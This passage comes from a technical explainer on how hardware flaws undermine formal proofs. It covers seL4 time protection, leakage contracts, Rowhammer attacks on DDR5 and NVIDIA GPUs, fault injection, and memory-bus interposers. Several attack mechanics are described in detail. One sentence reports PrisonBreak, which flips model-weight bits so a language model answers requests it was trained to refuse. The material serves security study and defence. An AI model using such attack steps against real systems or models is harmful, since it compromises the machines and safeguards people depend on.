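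The main argument against relying on these compilers is their narrow coverage. The modified CompCert supports only x86. *Let's DOIT* describes Jasmin's support for Arm as immature and limited to one 32-bit instruction set. Yet Schneider and colleagues found the most leaks on less common architectures, where developers have few alternatives to GCC and LLVM. Linux distributions use those two compilers for all their security libraries, and rewriting a large C library in Jasmin would take a lot of work. The proofs also become outdated, as Jasmin's constant-time proof has.

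The effort seems worthwhile for widely used code on common processors, such as ML-KEM on x86, because a small amount of code protects many people. For everything else, checking the binaries is the realistic option for now. Schneider and colleagues suggest that library developers publish which compilers, settings and processors they have tested, and test continuously on as many as possible. Libsodium's developers already test on more than 20 platforms before a release. The study flagged 13,341 leaks, many of them repeats. Only two were in Libsodium, though it is also the smallest of the eight libraries.

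## Can a kernel be proved free of timing leaks?

Constant-time code protects only the program written that way, so the operating system has to stop a malicious program from passing private data it has been given to a cooperating program. The malicious program could do this by, for instance, filling a cache to send a 1 and leaving the cache alone to send a 0.

Time protection stops one domain, a group of programs that should be isolated from other groups, from affecting another's timing through shared hardware. Ge, Chothia and colleagues (2018), in *Time Protection*, proposed mechanisms for doing this and built them into an experimental version of seL4. The kernel must either divide each piece of shared hardware state between the domains or reset it whenever the processor switches from one domain to the next.

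### Colouring the cache

A cache consists of sets, each with room for a few lines, and certain bits of a line's address determine its set. In the larger caches, some of these bits are also part of the physical page number, and the operating system chooses which physical pages a program gets. Pages that compete for the same sets have the same "colour". If a cache has size S and w places in each set, and pages have size P, then

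> number of colours = S / (w × P)

One of the test machines, an Arm board, had a 1,024 KiB second-level cache with 16 places per set. With 4 KiB pages, this cache has 1,024 / (16 × 4) = 16 colours. If one domain gets only pages with colours 0 to 7 and another gets only pages with colours 8 to 15, neither can push the other's data out of this cache.

Colouring does not work for the small first-level caches. On the x86 test machine the formula gives 32 / (8 × 4) = 1 colour, so all pages share the whole cache. The kernel can't colour the TLB or the branch predictors either, so it has to reset all this on-core state each time it switches domains. Resetting doesn't help if two domains use a core at the same time, so system builders must turn hyperthreading off or give all of a core's threads to one domain.

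The kernel's code is another shared resource. Ge and colleagues coloured only the programs' memory and had a sender make one of three system calls or none. A receiver that monitored the kernel's traces in the cache obtained 0.79 bits every two milliseconds, or 395 bits per second. Giving each domain its own coloured copy of the kernel reduced the 0.79 bits to 0.0006.

### A switch from one domain to another

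Suppose domain A's time is up and domain B is next. The kernel of Ge and colleagues goes through these steps:

1. A timer interrupt stops A and starts the kernel.
2. The kernel blocks A's device interrupts. Otherwise A could program a device to interrupt B, and B would notice.
3. It switches to B's copy of the kernel and unblocks B's interrupts.
4. It flushes the on-core state: the first-level caches, the TLB and the branch predictors.
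5. It reads the little data that the kernel copies still share, so that this data is in the cache whatever A did.
6. It waits until a fixed time after the timer interrupt.
7. It sets the timer again and starts B.

The wait in step 6 is called padding. Flushing a data cache writes all modified lines back to memory, which takes longer if A has modified many. Without padding, B could learn something about A from how late B's turn started. On the Arm board this channel carried 1.4 bits per measurement. The fixed time must be at least as long as the slowest possible switch, and Ge and colleagues set it to 62.5 microseconds on Arm and 58.8 on x86.

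### Which channels closed

Ge and colleagues tested each resource with a sender that varied its use of the resource and a receiver that timed its own accesses. They calculated how much the receiver learned from each signal, in thousandths of a bit. Random noise can look like a small leak, so they also shuffled the data to find how large a leak could appear by chance. That limit is in brackets.

| Resource | x86, unprotected | x86, protected | Arm, unprotected | Arm, protected |
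|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-level data cache | 4,000 | 0.6 (0.6) | 2,000 | 30.2 (39.7) |
| First-level instruction cache | 300 | 0.8 (0.5) | 2,500 | 4.9 (5.2) |
| TLB | 2,300 | 16.8 (23.9) | 600 | 1.9 (2.2) |
| Branch targets | 1,500 | 0.4 (0.4) | 7.5 | 62.2 (73.5) |
| Branch history | 1,000 | 0.0 (0.0) | 1,000 | 0.2 (54.4) |
| Second-level cache | 2,700 | 50.5 (3.7) | 1,900 | 1.4 (1.4) |

Most of the channels closed, as far as these tests could detect. The result for branch targets on Arm is weak evidence, because the noise limit was about ten times the original leak.

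The second-level cache on x86 still leaked. Ge and colleagues blamed the prefetcher, which loads data that it expects a program to need soon. With the prefetcher switched off, the leak fell to 6.4, still above the noise limit of 4.1. The x86 processor also had no instruction for flushing only the first-level caches, so the kernel had to push out their contents by reading through a large buffer and jumping through a long chain of instructions. This method relies on guesses about how the caches replace lines. Sison reports in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* that Ge found x86 and two Arm platforms had no instruction to flush many parts of the on-core state, and sometimes no way to disable those parts.

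The overhead was modest. A switch took about 30 microseconds before padding, whereas flushing every cache took 271 on x86 and 414 on Arm. With half the cache, most programs in a standard benchmark slowed by less than 2% on x86 and less than 1% on Arm, though one slowed by 6.5% on Arm. Padding added at most 0.7%. Sending messages between programs, which microkernels do constantly, became about 14% slower on Arm.

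### How to prove it without modelling the cache

Measurements can reveal timing leaks, but they can't show that there are none. Proving there are none seems to require an exact model of the caches and the order of every memory access. But manufacturers don't publish their cache designs in that much detail, and both compilers and processors reorder memory accesses.

Buckley, Sison and colleagues (2023), in *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels*, found a way around this. Their model, in the proof assistant Isabelle, divides the hardware's hidden state into three parts: state that the kernel can flush, state that it can partition, and the clock. Instead of the exact sequence of accesses, the model records only a set T of addresses that the kernel might touch while it works for a domain. If T is {1, 2}, the hardware might read 1 and then write 2, or do the reverse, or read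 1 a hundred times. The proof covers every such sequence. The main condition is that

> T ⊆ the memory of the running domain

with an exception for the kernel's global data.

Suppose A has a secret and B runs next. The model assumes the worst case, in which A's secret affects all the on-core state, A's own part of the larger caches and the time the switch takes. The flush then resets the on-core state to a fixed value, and padding makes the switch end at a fixed time. B can't observe A's part of the larger caches. So everything B can observe when it starts is the same whatever the secret was.

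The set T can be larger than necessary. If the kernel reads one entry of a table, T may include the whole table, as long as the table belongs to the running domain. This makes it easier to extend the result to the C code. Refinement does not normally preserve confidentiality. For example, if a specification allows a random-number function to return any integer, an implementation that returns a password satisfies it. But if the C code touches only addresses in T, a proof about all sequences of accesses within T covers it.

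The theorem that Isabelle checked is conditional. If a kernel meets a version of seL4's confidentiality property that also tracks T, touches only the permitted addresses and carries out the switch correctly, then the confidentiality property extends to the hidden hardware state. The theorem also relies on a hardware–software contract, a formal statement of what a processor may leak or must let software clear. For time protection the contract requires the following:

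- An operation resets all on-core state, and how long it takes depends only on that state.
- The larger caches can be partitioned, and the speed of an access depends only on addresses that compete for the same space.
- Software can wait until a fixed time, and every flush has a known worst-case duration.

### An instruction that clears the core

Researchers added the missing flush to CVA6, an open-source RISC-V core that can run a full operating system. *Systematic Prevention of On-Core Timing Channels by Full Temporal Partitioning* (2022) describes the new instruction, fence.t. It pads its own duration and resets everything in the core outside the documented instruction-set state, so nobody has to list in advance which parts might leak. According to Buckley and colleagues, fence.t makes the core 0.4% larger, takes no longer than flushing the first-level data cache, and closes all known timing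 channels on that processor.

Buckley and colleagues used this core to repeat the test of the channel through the kernel's code. They measured a leak of 9.6 thousandths of a bit when the domains shared one kernel. When each domain had its own kernel, they measured 0.1 thousandths of a bit, which was no more than noise.

The formal tool AutoCC found three counterexamples to noninterference in CVA6, and the designers fixed them. Wistoff (2024), one of those designers, reported this at a seL4 conference. Wistoff also reported that a research chip combining fence.t with a partitionable last-level cache had gone to manufacture.

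### Why prefetching had to go

Formal work also exposed a flaw in step 5 of the original switch. Ge and colleagues had assumed that reading all the shared data would always leave the cache in the same state, but Buckley and colleagues realised that this is not guaranteed. Suppose a cache set has four places and some of them hold A's lines. When the kernel reads four shared lines, the cache may evict one that the kernel has just loaded instead of an older line. Which line it evicts can depend on a hidden record of earlier accesses, including A's. Without knowing the replacement policy, nobody can prove that any sequence of ordinary reads gives a fixed result.

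The problem turned out to be avoidable for the kernel's own data. In the version that Buckley and colleagues are verifying, almost all of this data can be partitioned. The rest specifies which domain runs next, and the kernel reads it only during a domain switch and always in the same order.

Memory that two domains share on purpose is harder to protect. Suppose the policy allows S to send data to T but not the reverse. When T reads the shared memory, it may evict some of S's lines from the cache, so S can tell from its own timing what T read. In a September talk, *Where are we with Time Protection?*, Sison (2026) reported tests of several remedies. Prefetching still leaked if the shared buffer was larger than the number of lines in a cache set. Copying the data between separate buffers closed the channel but added about 19–34% overhead per page. Reserving colours for shared memory wastes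 space when there are only 16.

The team is therefore using a new last-level cache on Cheshire, a RISC-V research platform based on CVA6. The kernel can divide this cache into partitions of different sizes and flush each one separately. In September the team was still adding padding to that flush.

### The unfinished proof

Nobody has yet proved that seL4 enforces time protection. Colouring restricts which memory programs can access, but the kernel can access any physical address. Liang (2025) explains in *Refining seL4's Accounting of Touched Addresses for Time Protection* that checking each kernel access at run time would be too slow, so someone has to prove that the kernel stays within the running domain's memory.

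The original plan was to update the set T in seL4's specification at each access. But many existing proofs rely on memory reads changing nothing, and each read now changed T. Sison counted more than 685 broken proofs, even after the team had repaired some, and expected more at lower levels.

The team has since switched to a fixed set of addresses for each domain. It aims to prove that no kernel object in a domain contains a reference to memory outside that set. If that holds, the kernel can't follow a reference to another domain's memory, so nobody has to record each access. In September, this proof was in progress for the abstract specification. For the C code, Liang demonstrated a method on the small part of the kernel that looks up and updates capabilities. The finished theorem would at first cover only domains that are not allowed to communicate at all.

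The proof would also depend on how the processor speculates. The model assumes that the hardware touches only addresses in T, and that its choices depend only on state visible to the running domain. Suppose A makes a system call and the processor, after a misprediction, transiently reads B's memory, as in Spectre. That read touches an address outside T, and the next access may depend on B's secret. The theorem would not apply to such a processor, however carefully the kernel flushed and padded.

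### Contracts about leakage

Guarnieri, Köpf and colleagues (2020), in *Hardware-Software Contracts for Secure Speculation*, proposed a way to state what a processor may reveal, including through speculation. A leakage contract assigns to each run of a program a list of things that an attacker might learn. For a program P with input i, call this list contract(P, i), and let observed(P, i) be what the attacker actually sees, cycle by cycle. The processor satisfies the contract if, for any two inputs i and j and the same initial state of caches and predictors,

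> contract(P, i) = contract(P, j) implies observed(P, i) = observed(P, j)

Programmers then have to ensure only that their secrets don't affect the contract's list. They don't need to know anything about the caches.

Reineke (2026), in *Foundations of Hardware-Software Leakage Contracts*, gives the example of a processor that takes 1 cycle to divide by 0 or 1 and 32 cycles to divide by anything else:

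| For each division, the contract reveals | Does the processor satisfy it? |
|---|---|
| the dividend | no: 5 ÷ 1 and 5 ÷ 42 give the same list but take different times |
| the divisor | yes |
| whether the divisor is 0 or 1 | yes |

The last contract is the most useful of the three because it lets a program divide by a secret that is always at least 2.

Two contracts for speculation are especially common. The first, seq-ct, permits a processor to leak only the branches and memory addresses of the correct run, which is the usual leakage trace for constant-time code. A processor vulnerable to Spectre violates this contract. The second, seq-arch, also permits leaking every value that the correct run loads from memory. That makes it too weak for cryptography, where a program has to load its key, but strong enough for a sandbox, which only has to keep untrusted code from learning data outside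 its own memory. *Coverage-Guided Pre-Silicon Fuzzing of Open-Source Processors based on Leakage Contracts* (2025) describes testing open processor designs against both contracts before manufacture.

### Testing closed chips

Intel, AMD and Arm don't publish their processors' designs, so outside researchers can only test the finished chips. Reineke describes tools such as Revizor and Scam-V, which generate a small program and two inputs for which the contract's lists are equal, run the program on the chip with each input, and compare the traces left in the cache. A difference that is not due to noise means the chip violates the contract.

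Revizor can find Spectre this way without being programmed to look for it. Later versions found several previously unknown speculative leaks in Intel and AMD processors, and Scam-V led to the discovery of one in Arm's Cortex-A53. However, a chip that passes may still leak when it runs a program that the tests didn't include.

Intel, Arm and RISC-V publish lists of fixed-time instructions, but these lists are not yet full leakage contracts. They don't rule out timing variations caused by speculation, and Reineke calls it an open question how to express their guarantees precisely.

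### Proofs about open designs

For open designs, researchers can reason about the RTL directly. The results so far show how much the size of the core matters:

| Processor | Type | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DarkRISCV, Sodor and Ibex | simple | proofs that they satisfy a contract, assuming they execute instructions correctly |
| A research core | simple, out of order | the same, by exhaustive search of its states |
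| BOOM | complex, out of order | a set of instructions that are safe to use on secrets |
| CVA6 | in order, runs a full operating system | a contract inferred from tests, without a proof that it is complete |

The result for BOOM is of limited use because the method excludes all branches and memory accesses, even those that involve only public data. Reineke concludes that verifying complex commercial cores will require better algorithms or processors designed from the start to satisfy a contract.

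The most complete proof is for a small processor. *Granite* (Lau, Erbsen and Chlipala, 2026) presents a core that runs a subset of the RISC-V instructions and has a four-stage pipeline, branch prediction and interrupts. The paper proves in Rocq that the core executes instructions correctly and that its timing satisfies a constant-time contract.

Lau and colleagues' proof compares the core with an imaginary copy, a "shadow core", that computes with dummy data instead of secrets. Whenever the contract allows something to leak, such as the outcome of a branch, the shadow core receives the real value. The proof shows that the two cores always have the same timing, so an attacker who times the real core learns nothing beyond what the contract allows to leak.

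The attempt to prove this exposed a mistake in the contract. On an interrupt, the processor jumps to an address stored in a special register. If a program writes a secret to that register, the secret affects which instructions run next. The contract did not list such writes as leaks, so the proof could not succeed until Lau and colleagues added them. An earlier project that verified constant-time software for RISC-V had missed the same problem.

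They then compiled an existing C implementation of the cipher Salsa20 with a standard compiler and checked the binary with a verified analysis tool. The combined theorem shows that this binary, running on this core, does not leak its secrets through timing, cycle by cycle. The theorem doesn't depend on the compiler, and a mistake in the contract can no longer make it false, because the contract is now only a step inside the proof. But users still have to trust an abstract model of memory whose timing may depend on addresses but not on data, since Lau and colleagues did not verify any caches. Users must also trust 200 lines of code that translate the design into a standard hardware language. The core can be synthesised for a programmable chip, but the team had not yet tested it as part of a complete system.

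### Buses, other cores and power

Neither line of work yet covers a whole multicore computer. Colouring protects a cache that several cores share. In one test by Ge and colleagues, a spy on one core could read a decryption key from the cache activity of a program on another, and colouring stopped it. But cores also share the connection to main memory. A sender can vary how much bandwidth it uses, and a receiver on another core can measure how much is left. Ge and colleagues avoided this by letting only one domain run at a time across all the cores, which is hardly practical for a cloud provider. Intel's feature for limiting each core's share of the bandwidth is only approximate, so it doesn't close the channel.

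Buckley and colleagues restrict their proof to a single core, partly because seL4's multicore verification is unfinished. They also leave out the memory controller, whose response time can depend on earlier requests. Wistoff described work on partitioning main memory and clearing the controller's state, but it was still in progress in 2024.

Time protection doesn't stop a program from revealing a secret through how long it takes to answer a permitted request, so cryptographic code still has to be constant-time. The timing proofs also don't cover leaks through power consumption, heat or electromagnetic radiation, although Reineke cites a separate proof that the Ibex core satisfies a contract about power.

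## What happens to a proof when an attacker flips bits?

Spectre and its relatives reveal data but do not alter memory, so seL4's integrity theorem still holds under these attacks. With Rowhammer, however, an ordinary program can change bits that it has no permission to write, just by reading its own memory very fast.

### How reading one row changes another

A memory chip stores each bit as electric charge in a capacitor. The capacitors sit in rows, and to read any bit the chip has to activate its whole row, which copies the row into a buffer. The charge leaks, so the chip refreshes every row at a fixed interval, which is 32 milliseconds in the GDDR6 memory of many graphics cards.

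Each activation also disturbs the neighbouring rows and makes their cells leak a little faster. If a program activates a row often enough before the neighbours' next refresh, a bit in one of them can flip. Bits flip more easily in denser chips. In *GDDRHammer*, Hu, Brown and colleagues put the minimum number of activations needed for a flip at about 139,000 for DDR3 memory, 10,000 for DDR4 and 4,800 for LPDDR4, which is common in phones. On the GDDR6 cards they tested, the typical number was around 11,000.

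A GDDR6 chip can activate a new row in the same bank (a section of the chip) about every 47 nanoseconds, which allows about 684,000 activations between two refreshes. Without a defence, an attacker therefore has about 60 times as many activations as they need to flip a bit.

### One flipped bit in a page table

The most useful bits for an attacker to flip are in page tables. These translate the addresses a program uses into frames, which are numbered pages of physical memory, and record whether the program may write to each frame.

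Sewell, Winwood and colleagues proved integrity for seL4 in *seL4 Enforces Integrity* (2011). Somewhat simplified, their theorem about a program A is:

> If a step by A changes the value at an address, then the policy lets A write to that address.

The proof needs an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. The part that matters here is:

> Every writable entry in A's page tables points to a frame that the policy lets A write.

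When A itself runs, it can write only through its page tables, so the invariant gives the theorem directly. When the kernel runs on A's behalf, it adds an entry only after checking that A holds a capability for the frame, so the invariant still holds afterwards. Now suppose A is malicious:

1. A asks for access to frame 72. The kernel checks A's capability and writes the entry "frame 72, writable".
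2. A reads its own memory over and over. In the entry, the bit worth 16 flips, and 72 (01001000) becomes 88 (01011000).
3. A writes to the same virtual address as before. The processor follows the entry, as its manual requires, and the data goes to frame 88.
4. Frame 88 holds another of A's page tables. A has now written an entry of its own choosing and can map any frame in the machine, including the kernel's.

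The invariant fails at step 2, although no kernel code misbehaved and the kernel need not have executed any instructions after step 1. The proof shows that if the invariant holds when a kernel function starts, it also holds when the function ends. That is still true, but the invariant no longer holds when the next function starts. The false assumption is the memory axiom that an address keeps its value until something writes to it.

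Most flips are less useful to an attacker than this one. Hu and colleagues could exploit only 9.2% of the flips they found on a graphics card. The others hit the wrong part of a page-table entry or were in rows that an attacker could not hammer from their own memory. None of the attacks below targeted seL4, but seL4 keeps its page tables in the same kinds of memory chips.

### Fifteen out of fifteen

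DDR5, the current generation of main memory, came with better defences and for some years seemed to resist Rowhammer. In *Phoenix*, first disclosed in September 2025, Marazzi, Razavi and colleagues (2026) reverse-engineered those defences and found far fewer blind spots than in DDR4's. The remaining ones were spread over so many refresh intervals that an attack had to stay synchronised with thousands of refreshes, which earlier methods failed to do. Phoenix detects when it has missed a refresh and resynchronises.

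The attack flipped bits on all 15 DDR5 modules tested. On a desktop computer with default settings, an ordinary user could become root, the administrator account with full control of the system, in as little as 109 seconds. According to The Hacker News, all the modules came from one maker, SK Hynix, and dated from 2021 to 2024, so the result does not give a failure rate for DDR5 in general. Tripling the refresh rate stopped the attack on the test systems. Nobody can update the memory chips, so the researchers expect them to stay vulnerable for many years.

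### Attacks from the graphics card

Graphics cards (GPUs) have their own memory and page tables. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) were the first to flip bits in that memory, on NVIDIA's RTX A6000 workstation card. They found only eight flips in four banks, but one was enough to cut an AI model's accuracy at classifying images from about 80% to 0.1%. That flip changed the exponent of one of the model's weights. In a common 16-bit number format, changing the exponent's top bit from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 65,536, so a weight of 0.5 becomes 32,768 and dominates the model's calculations.

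Other attacks cause subtler damage. OneFlip activates unintended behaviour by flipping a single bit in a model's weights. PrisonBreak flips at most 25 bits to make a language model answer requests that its developers trained it to refuse.

In April 2026, three teams went beyond corrupting data and took over the whole computer. *GDDRHammer* corrupts a GPU page-table entry. *GeForge* (Wan, Guo and colleagues) corrupts the page directory one level above, which points to the tables. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) also attacks the page tables. A fourth attack, *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026), followed in August.

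| Attack | NVIDIA cards with flips | Takes over the computer with the IOMMU on? | Works with error correction on? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDDRHammer | 16 of 17 RTX A6000; none of 8 RTX 6000 Ada | no | no |
| GeForge | RTX 3060, RTX A6000 | no | no |
| GPUBreach | RTX A6000 | yes | no |
| GPUThor | RTX A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000 | yes | yes, on the A6000 |

A GPU page-table entry has a field that specifies whether an address is in the card's memory or the computer's. An attacker who controls the entries can therefore point them at the computer's main memory. Enabling the IOMMU, which confines devices to permitted addresses, blocks this. However, Schneier (2026) notes in *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* that the IOMMU is off by default in BIOS settings.

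Even with the IOMMU on, the card can access the buffers it shares with its driver, which runs inside the Linux kernel. GPUBreach puts false data in those buffers. The driver read a message's length from the buffer without checking it and copied too much data, overwriting pointers next to the destination. Lin and colleagues found dozens of places where the driver used the card's data without checking it. These are ordinary software bugs, and a proof that treated everything from the card as arbitrary input would have exposed them.

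The attacks that need the IOMMU turned off are a harder problem for seL4. System builders who use direct memory access are supposed to verify the drivers that control it, but a bit flip could change the addresses in the GPU's page tables after a verified driver had written them correctly.

GPUBreach also reduced the accuracy of five image classifiers from 57–80% to about 0.1% without modifying their weights. It did this by changing one branch instruction in NVIDIA's matrix library, and the classifiers' running time changed by less than 7%. In a separate test, it recovered the private key from 44 of 1,000 key exchanges that another program carried out on the GPU.

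The low flip counts that had made GPUs look fairly safe mostly reflected the limits of early attacks. GPUHammer found the equivalent of 16 flips per gigabyte on an A6000, while GPUThor found about 114,000 on the same model. Hu and colleagues had concluded from their experiments that it was best to hammer the target's neighbours no more intensively than the decoy rows that distract the defences. GPUThor gets far more flips by hammering the neighbours more intensively than the decoys, an approach that followed from the discovery that the GPU had been merging repeated accesses. GPUThor found no flips on the cards tested with GDDR6X, HBM or newer GDDR6 memory, but that may also reflect the limits of the attack.

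### What the defences guarantee

**Target row refresh (TRR)** is designed to detect rows that a program activates suspiciously often and refresh their neighbours early. Manufacturers do not publish how their versions work, so there is no stated guarantee to prove. According to Hu and colleagues, trackers that count activations typically follow about 16 rows per bank. If a refresh window allows 684,000 activations and a flip takes 11,000, an attacker could bring 62 rows to the threshold in one window, which is more than a 16-entry tracker can follow.

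A large enough tracker can be proved not to miss a heavily activated row. Graphene (Park and colleagues, 2020) uses a counting method with k counters, which guarantees that after W activations, any row activated more than W / (k + 1) times is among the k rows being tracked. For the figures above, k has to be at least 62, and more in practice because a victim row has neighbours on both sides.

Random refreshing needs no counters at all. Kim, Daly and colleagues suggested it in *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them* (2014), the paper that made Rowhammer widely known. In a simplified version, each activation triggers a refresh of the neighbours with a small probability p. The chance that n activations in a row trigger none is

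> (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.001, this gives:

| Activations needed for a flip | Chance that one attempt escapes |
|---|---|
| 139,000 (DDR3) | 1 in 10⁶⁰ |
| 11,000 (GDDR6) | 1 in 60,000 |
| 4,800 (LPDDR4) | 1 in 122 |

The defence was very strong for DDR3. For GDDR6, an attempt takes about half a millisecond, so an attacker could expect to succeed within about half a minute. Raising p to 0.01 reduces the chance of success against LPDDR4 to about 1 in 10²¹, but requires ten times as many extra refreshes. The formula is correct in every row of the table, but whether the defence works depends on a physical threshold that has fallen with each generation.

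**Error-correcting memory (ECC)** stores extra bits with each block of data. Its guarantee is a small theorem about how many bits have flipped. In the usual scheme, any two valid patterns differ in at least four places:

- After one flip, exactly one valid pattern is a single step away, so the memory can restore it.
- After two flips, no valid pattern is a single step away, so the memory reports an error that it can't correct.
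- After three flips, the nearest valid pattern may be a different one, also a single step away. The memory then "corrects" the data by flipping a fourth bit and reports success.

Lin and colleagues observed all of this with GPUThor on an A6000. In four banks with ECC on, they caused 94 uncorrectable errors and one triple flip. The card added a fourth wrong bit to the triple flip and recorded a corrected error. They used the triple flip to gain root access with the IOMMU on. Double flips were also exploitable, but only with the IOMMU off, because the card kept running for about 10 milliseconds after detecting an error, which was long enough to take over the computer.

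The researchers could not switch ECC on for the other three models, which they rented from a cloud provider. NVIDIA had recommended ECC as the main defence. NVIDIA issued a new security notice on 21 August, according to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*. ECC is still worth having, since it stopped the earlier GPU attacks and forces an attacker to find two or three weak cells close together. But it uses 6.25% of the card's memory and can slow programs by up to 10%, and two cloud providers left it off by default.

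**Per-row activation counting (PRAC)** gives every row its own counter. When a counter reaches a limit, the chip signals the memory controller to pause and allow time for extra refreshes. Google's *Supporting Rowhammer research to protect the DRAM ecosystem* describes this as deterministic, whereas TRR and ECC only make attacks less likely to work. The security argument is short:

> limit + activations that can still happen before the refresh < activations needed for a flip

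The second term is easy to underestimate. In *MOAT*, Qureshi and Qazi showed that an earlier design with a counter for every row and a limit of 128 activations could let a row reach 1,150, because rows had to queue for their refresh. They then proved that their own design, with a limit of 64, is safe on memory that needs at least 99 activations to flip a bit.

Such a proof still assumes that only activations of nearby rows do harm, and that the measured threshold is correct. Researchers have since found that keeping a row open for longer flips bits after fewer activations (RowPress), that a row can affect cells two rows away (Half-Double), and that disturbance can also travel along columns (ColumnDisturb). Designers can allow for each effect once they know of it. PRAC is an approved standard, but the DDR5 systems Google examined did not support it.

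### Voltage, clocks and lasers

Rowhammer needs only permission to run a program. Other ways to force errors need more. In a processor, signals pass through logic between one clock tick and the next, and the result has to arrive before a register stores it:

> time through the logic + time the register needs < time between ticks

Lowering the voltage slows the logic, and speeding up the clock gives it less time to finish. Either way, a register may store a wrong value even though every gate is sound and the RTL is correct. A laser can flip a stored bit or switch a transistor directly.

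| Method | Access needed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Lowering the voltage by software | administrator rights | *Plundervolt* (2019): wrong results inside Intel's SGX enclaves |
| Raising the clock speed by software | control of the operating system | *CLKSCREW* (2017): keys from the protected area of an Arm phone |
| A brief drop in supply voltage | wires attached to the circuit board | *One Glitch to Rule Them All* (2021): unauthorised code on AMD's security processor |
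| A flash or laser | an opened chip package | Skorobogatov and Anderson (2002): single bits in a microcontroller |

A kernel can protect itself from the first two attacks by denying ordinary programs access to the voltage and clock controls. These attacks matter most for enclaves, areas of memory that the processor is supposed to protect even from the computer's administrator. The other two attacks violate seL4's stated assumption that nobody has tampered with the chip.

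One wrong result can be enough to reveal a key. Boneh, DeMillo and Lipton showed this in the 1990s for RSA signatures. A signer usually computes a signature in two halves, one for each secret prime, and combines them. Take the primes 5 and 11, whose product 55 is public, and the public exponent 3. The correct signature for the message 2 is 18, because 18³ leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 55. If a fault spoils only the half that belongs to 11, the signer might output 8 instead. Anyone can then compute

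> 8³ − 2 = 510

The largest number that divides both 510 and 55 is 5, one of the secret primes. A proof that the signing code is correct would not rule out this leak, because the proof covers only runs in which the processor multiplies correctly.

### Interposers on the memory bus

An interposer is a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its socket. Three attacks from 2025 used interposers to defeat enclaves on servers. All three require someone, such as a dishonest data centre employee, to open the machine.

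*Battering RAM*, by researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, used a DDR4 interposer that costs about $50. The interposer behaves normally while the computer starts and checks its memory, then later redirects some addresses to others. The processor encrypts enclave memory, but on these servers it does not check that the data it reads back is the latest version. An attacker can therefore save an encrypted block and return it after the enclave has written newer data, and the old block will still decrypt correctly. This attack violates the memory axiom without flipping a bit, and the researchers used it against both Intel and AMD enclaves.

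*WireTap* and *TEE.fail*, from teams at Georgia Tech and Purdue, describe attacks that only read traffic on the memory bus, using equipment costing less than $1,000. *WireTap* worked on DDR4 and *TEE.fail* on DDR5. The memory encryption is deterministic, so the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted value. The teams recovered secret keys by observing which encrypted values recurred during a signature. Some were attestation keys, which a processor uses to sign a statement telling a remote user that a genuine enclave is running their program. An attacker with such a key can forge that statement.

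Intel and AMD replied that these products don't promise to resist physical attacks. That is consistent with their documentation, but many customers use enclaves because they don't want to trust whoever runs the data centre. Intel's earlier enclaves used a tree of counters to detect old data, but could protect only a small amount of memory. The server versions dropped that check so they could protect more. Google concluded that memory encryption without cryptographic integrity offers "no valuable defense" against Rowhammer.

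### Proofs that allow for faults

Instead of assuming that the hardware never errs, a proof can include a fault model, which specifies what may go wrong and how often. A typical theorem then has this form:

> In every run with at most k faults of the listed kinds, the output is correct or the program stops with an error.

Perry, Mackey and colleagues proved such a theorem for k = 1 in *Fault-tolerant Typed Assembly Language* (2007). A program in their language computes everything twice, in separate registers. Special hardware compares the two copies of a value before it goes to memory. A type checker rejects any program that mixes up the copies, for example by calculating both from the same register. The fault model allows one register to change to any value at any moment, and assumes memory has its own protection.

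Suppose the right answer is 10:

| Faults | First copy | Second copy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 10 | 10 | outputs 10 |
| one | 14 | 10 | stops |
| two, different | 14 | 11 | stops |
| two, identical | 14 | 14 | outputs 14 |

The theorem requires at most one fault, so it does not cover the last row. With three copies and a majority vote, the program could continue after one fault, but two copies with the same fault would outvote the correct one.

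Whether this matters depends on what causes the faults. Two cosmic rays are very unlikely to hit the same calculation, let alone the same bit, but an attacker who has learned how to cause a certain fault can cause it again when the second copy runs. A value of k that is more than large enough for radiation may therefore be too small for an attacker, and the proof cannot show this.

The signer can block the RSA attack by checking the signature before releasing it. In the example, 8³ leaves a remainder of 17, not 2, so the signer would withhold the result. But a second fault could make the processor skip the check. Rauzy and Guilley (2014) analysed several protected versions of RSA with a formal tool. They found attacks on Shamir's well-known countermeasure and proved that another, by Aumüller and colleagues, resists any single fault in their model. They could prove that it resists two faults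 only by assuming a weaker attacker.

An optimising compiler may also delete a duplicated calculation because it looks redundant, just as GCC deleted the protection against Spectre. CompCert's theorem would permit this, because on a machine without faults the program behaves the same with or without the duplicate. The proof therefore has to cover the compiled program or show that the compiler preserves the duplication.

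Even within the fault model, an attacker may want the system to stop with an error. On the A6000 with ECC on, GPUThor caused about one uncorrectable error an hour, and each one made the card unusable until a reset. If a cloud provider needs 18 minutes to restore a machine, the attack would take it out of service for roughly five and a half hours a day.

IronFleet and Verdi, the verified systems that keep copies of a service on several servers, are proved to tolerate crashes as long as a majority of the servers keeps running. But a server with a flipped bit may keep running and send wrong answers, and their fault model excludes this. Protocols that tolerate f such servers generally need 3f + 1 servers instead of 2f + 1, and they also assume that an attacker cannot corrupt more than f. If all the servers use the same type of memory, an attack that works on one may well work on the rest.

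## How often do processors silently compute wrong results?

A processor can also compute a wrong result when nobody is attacking it. If it reports no error, engineers call this silent data corruption. The proof's assumption about the hardware then fails, as it does when a bit flips in memory.

Hardware errors have several causes, which Vavelidou, Fuller and colleagues (2026), in *ITHICA*, distinguish as follows:

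| Cause | Which chips it affects | Does the error recur? |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing defect | single chips, each in its own way | yes |
| Wear | single chips, after long use | yes |
| Radiation | any chip, at random | no |
| Design bug | most or all chips of a model | yes |

Some manufacturing defects cause no errors until the chip has run for weeks or months, so they are easy to mistake for wear. A proof about a processor's RTL can expose design bugs but none of the other three causes.

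### A file size of zero

*Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues, 2021) describes a case at Facebook, now Meta, which stored files in compressed form. Before decompressing a file, a program calculated the file's size and skipped the file if the size was zero. The calculation gave zero for some non-empty files, so the program never wrote them to the output database, and the applications that needed them reported lost data.

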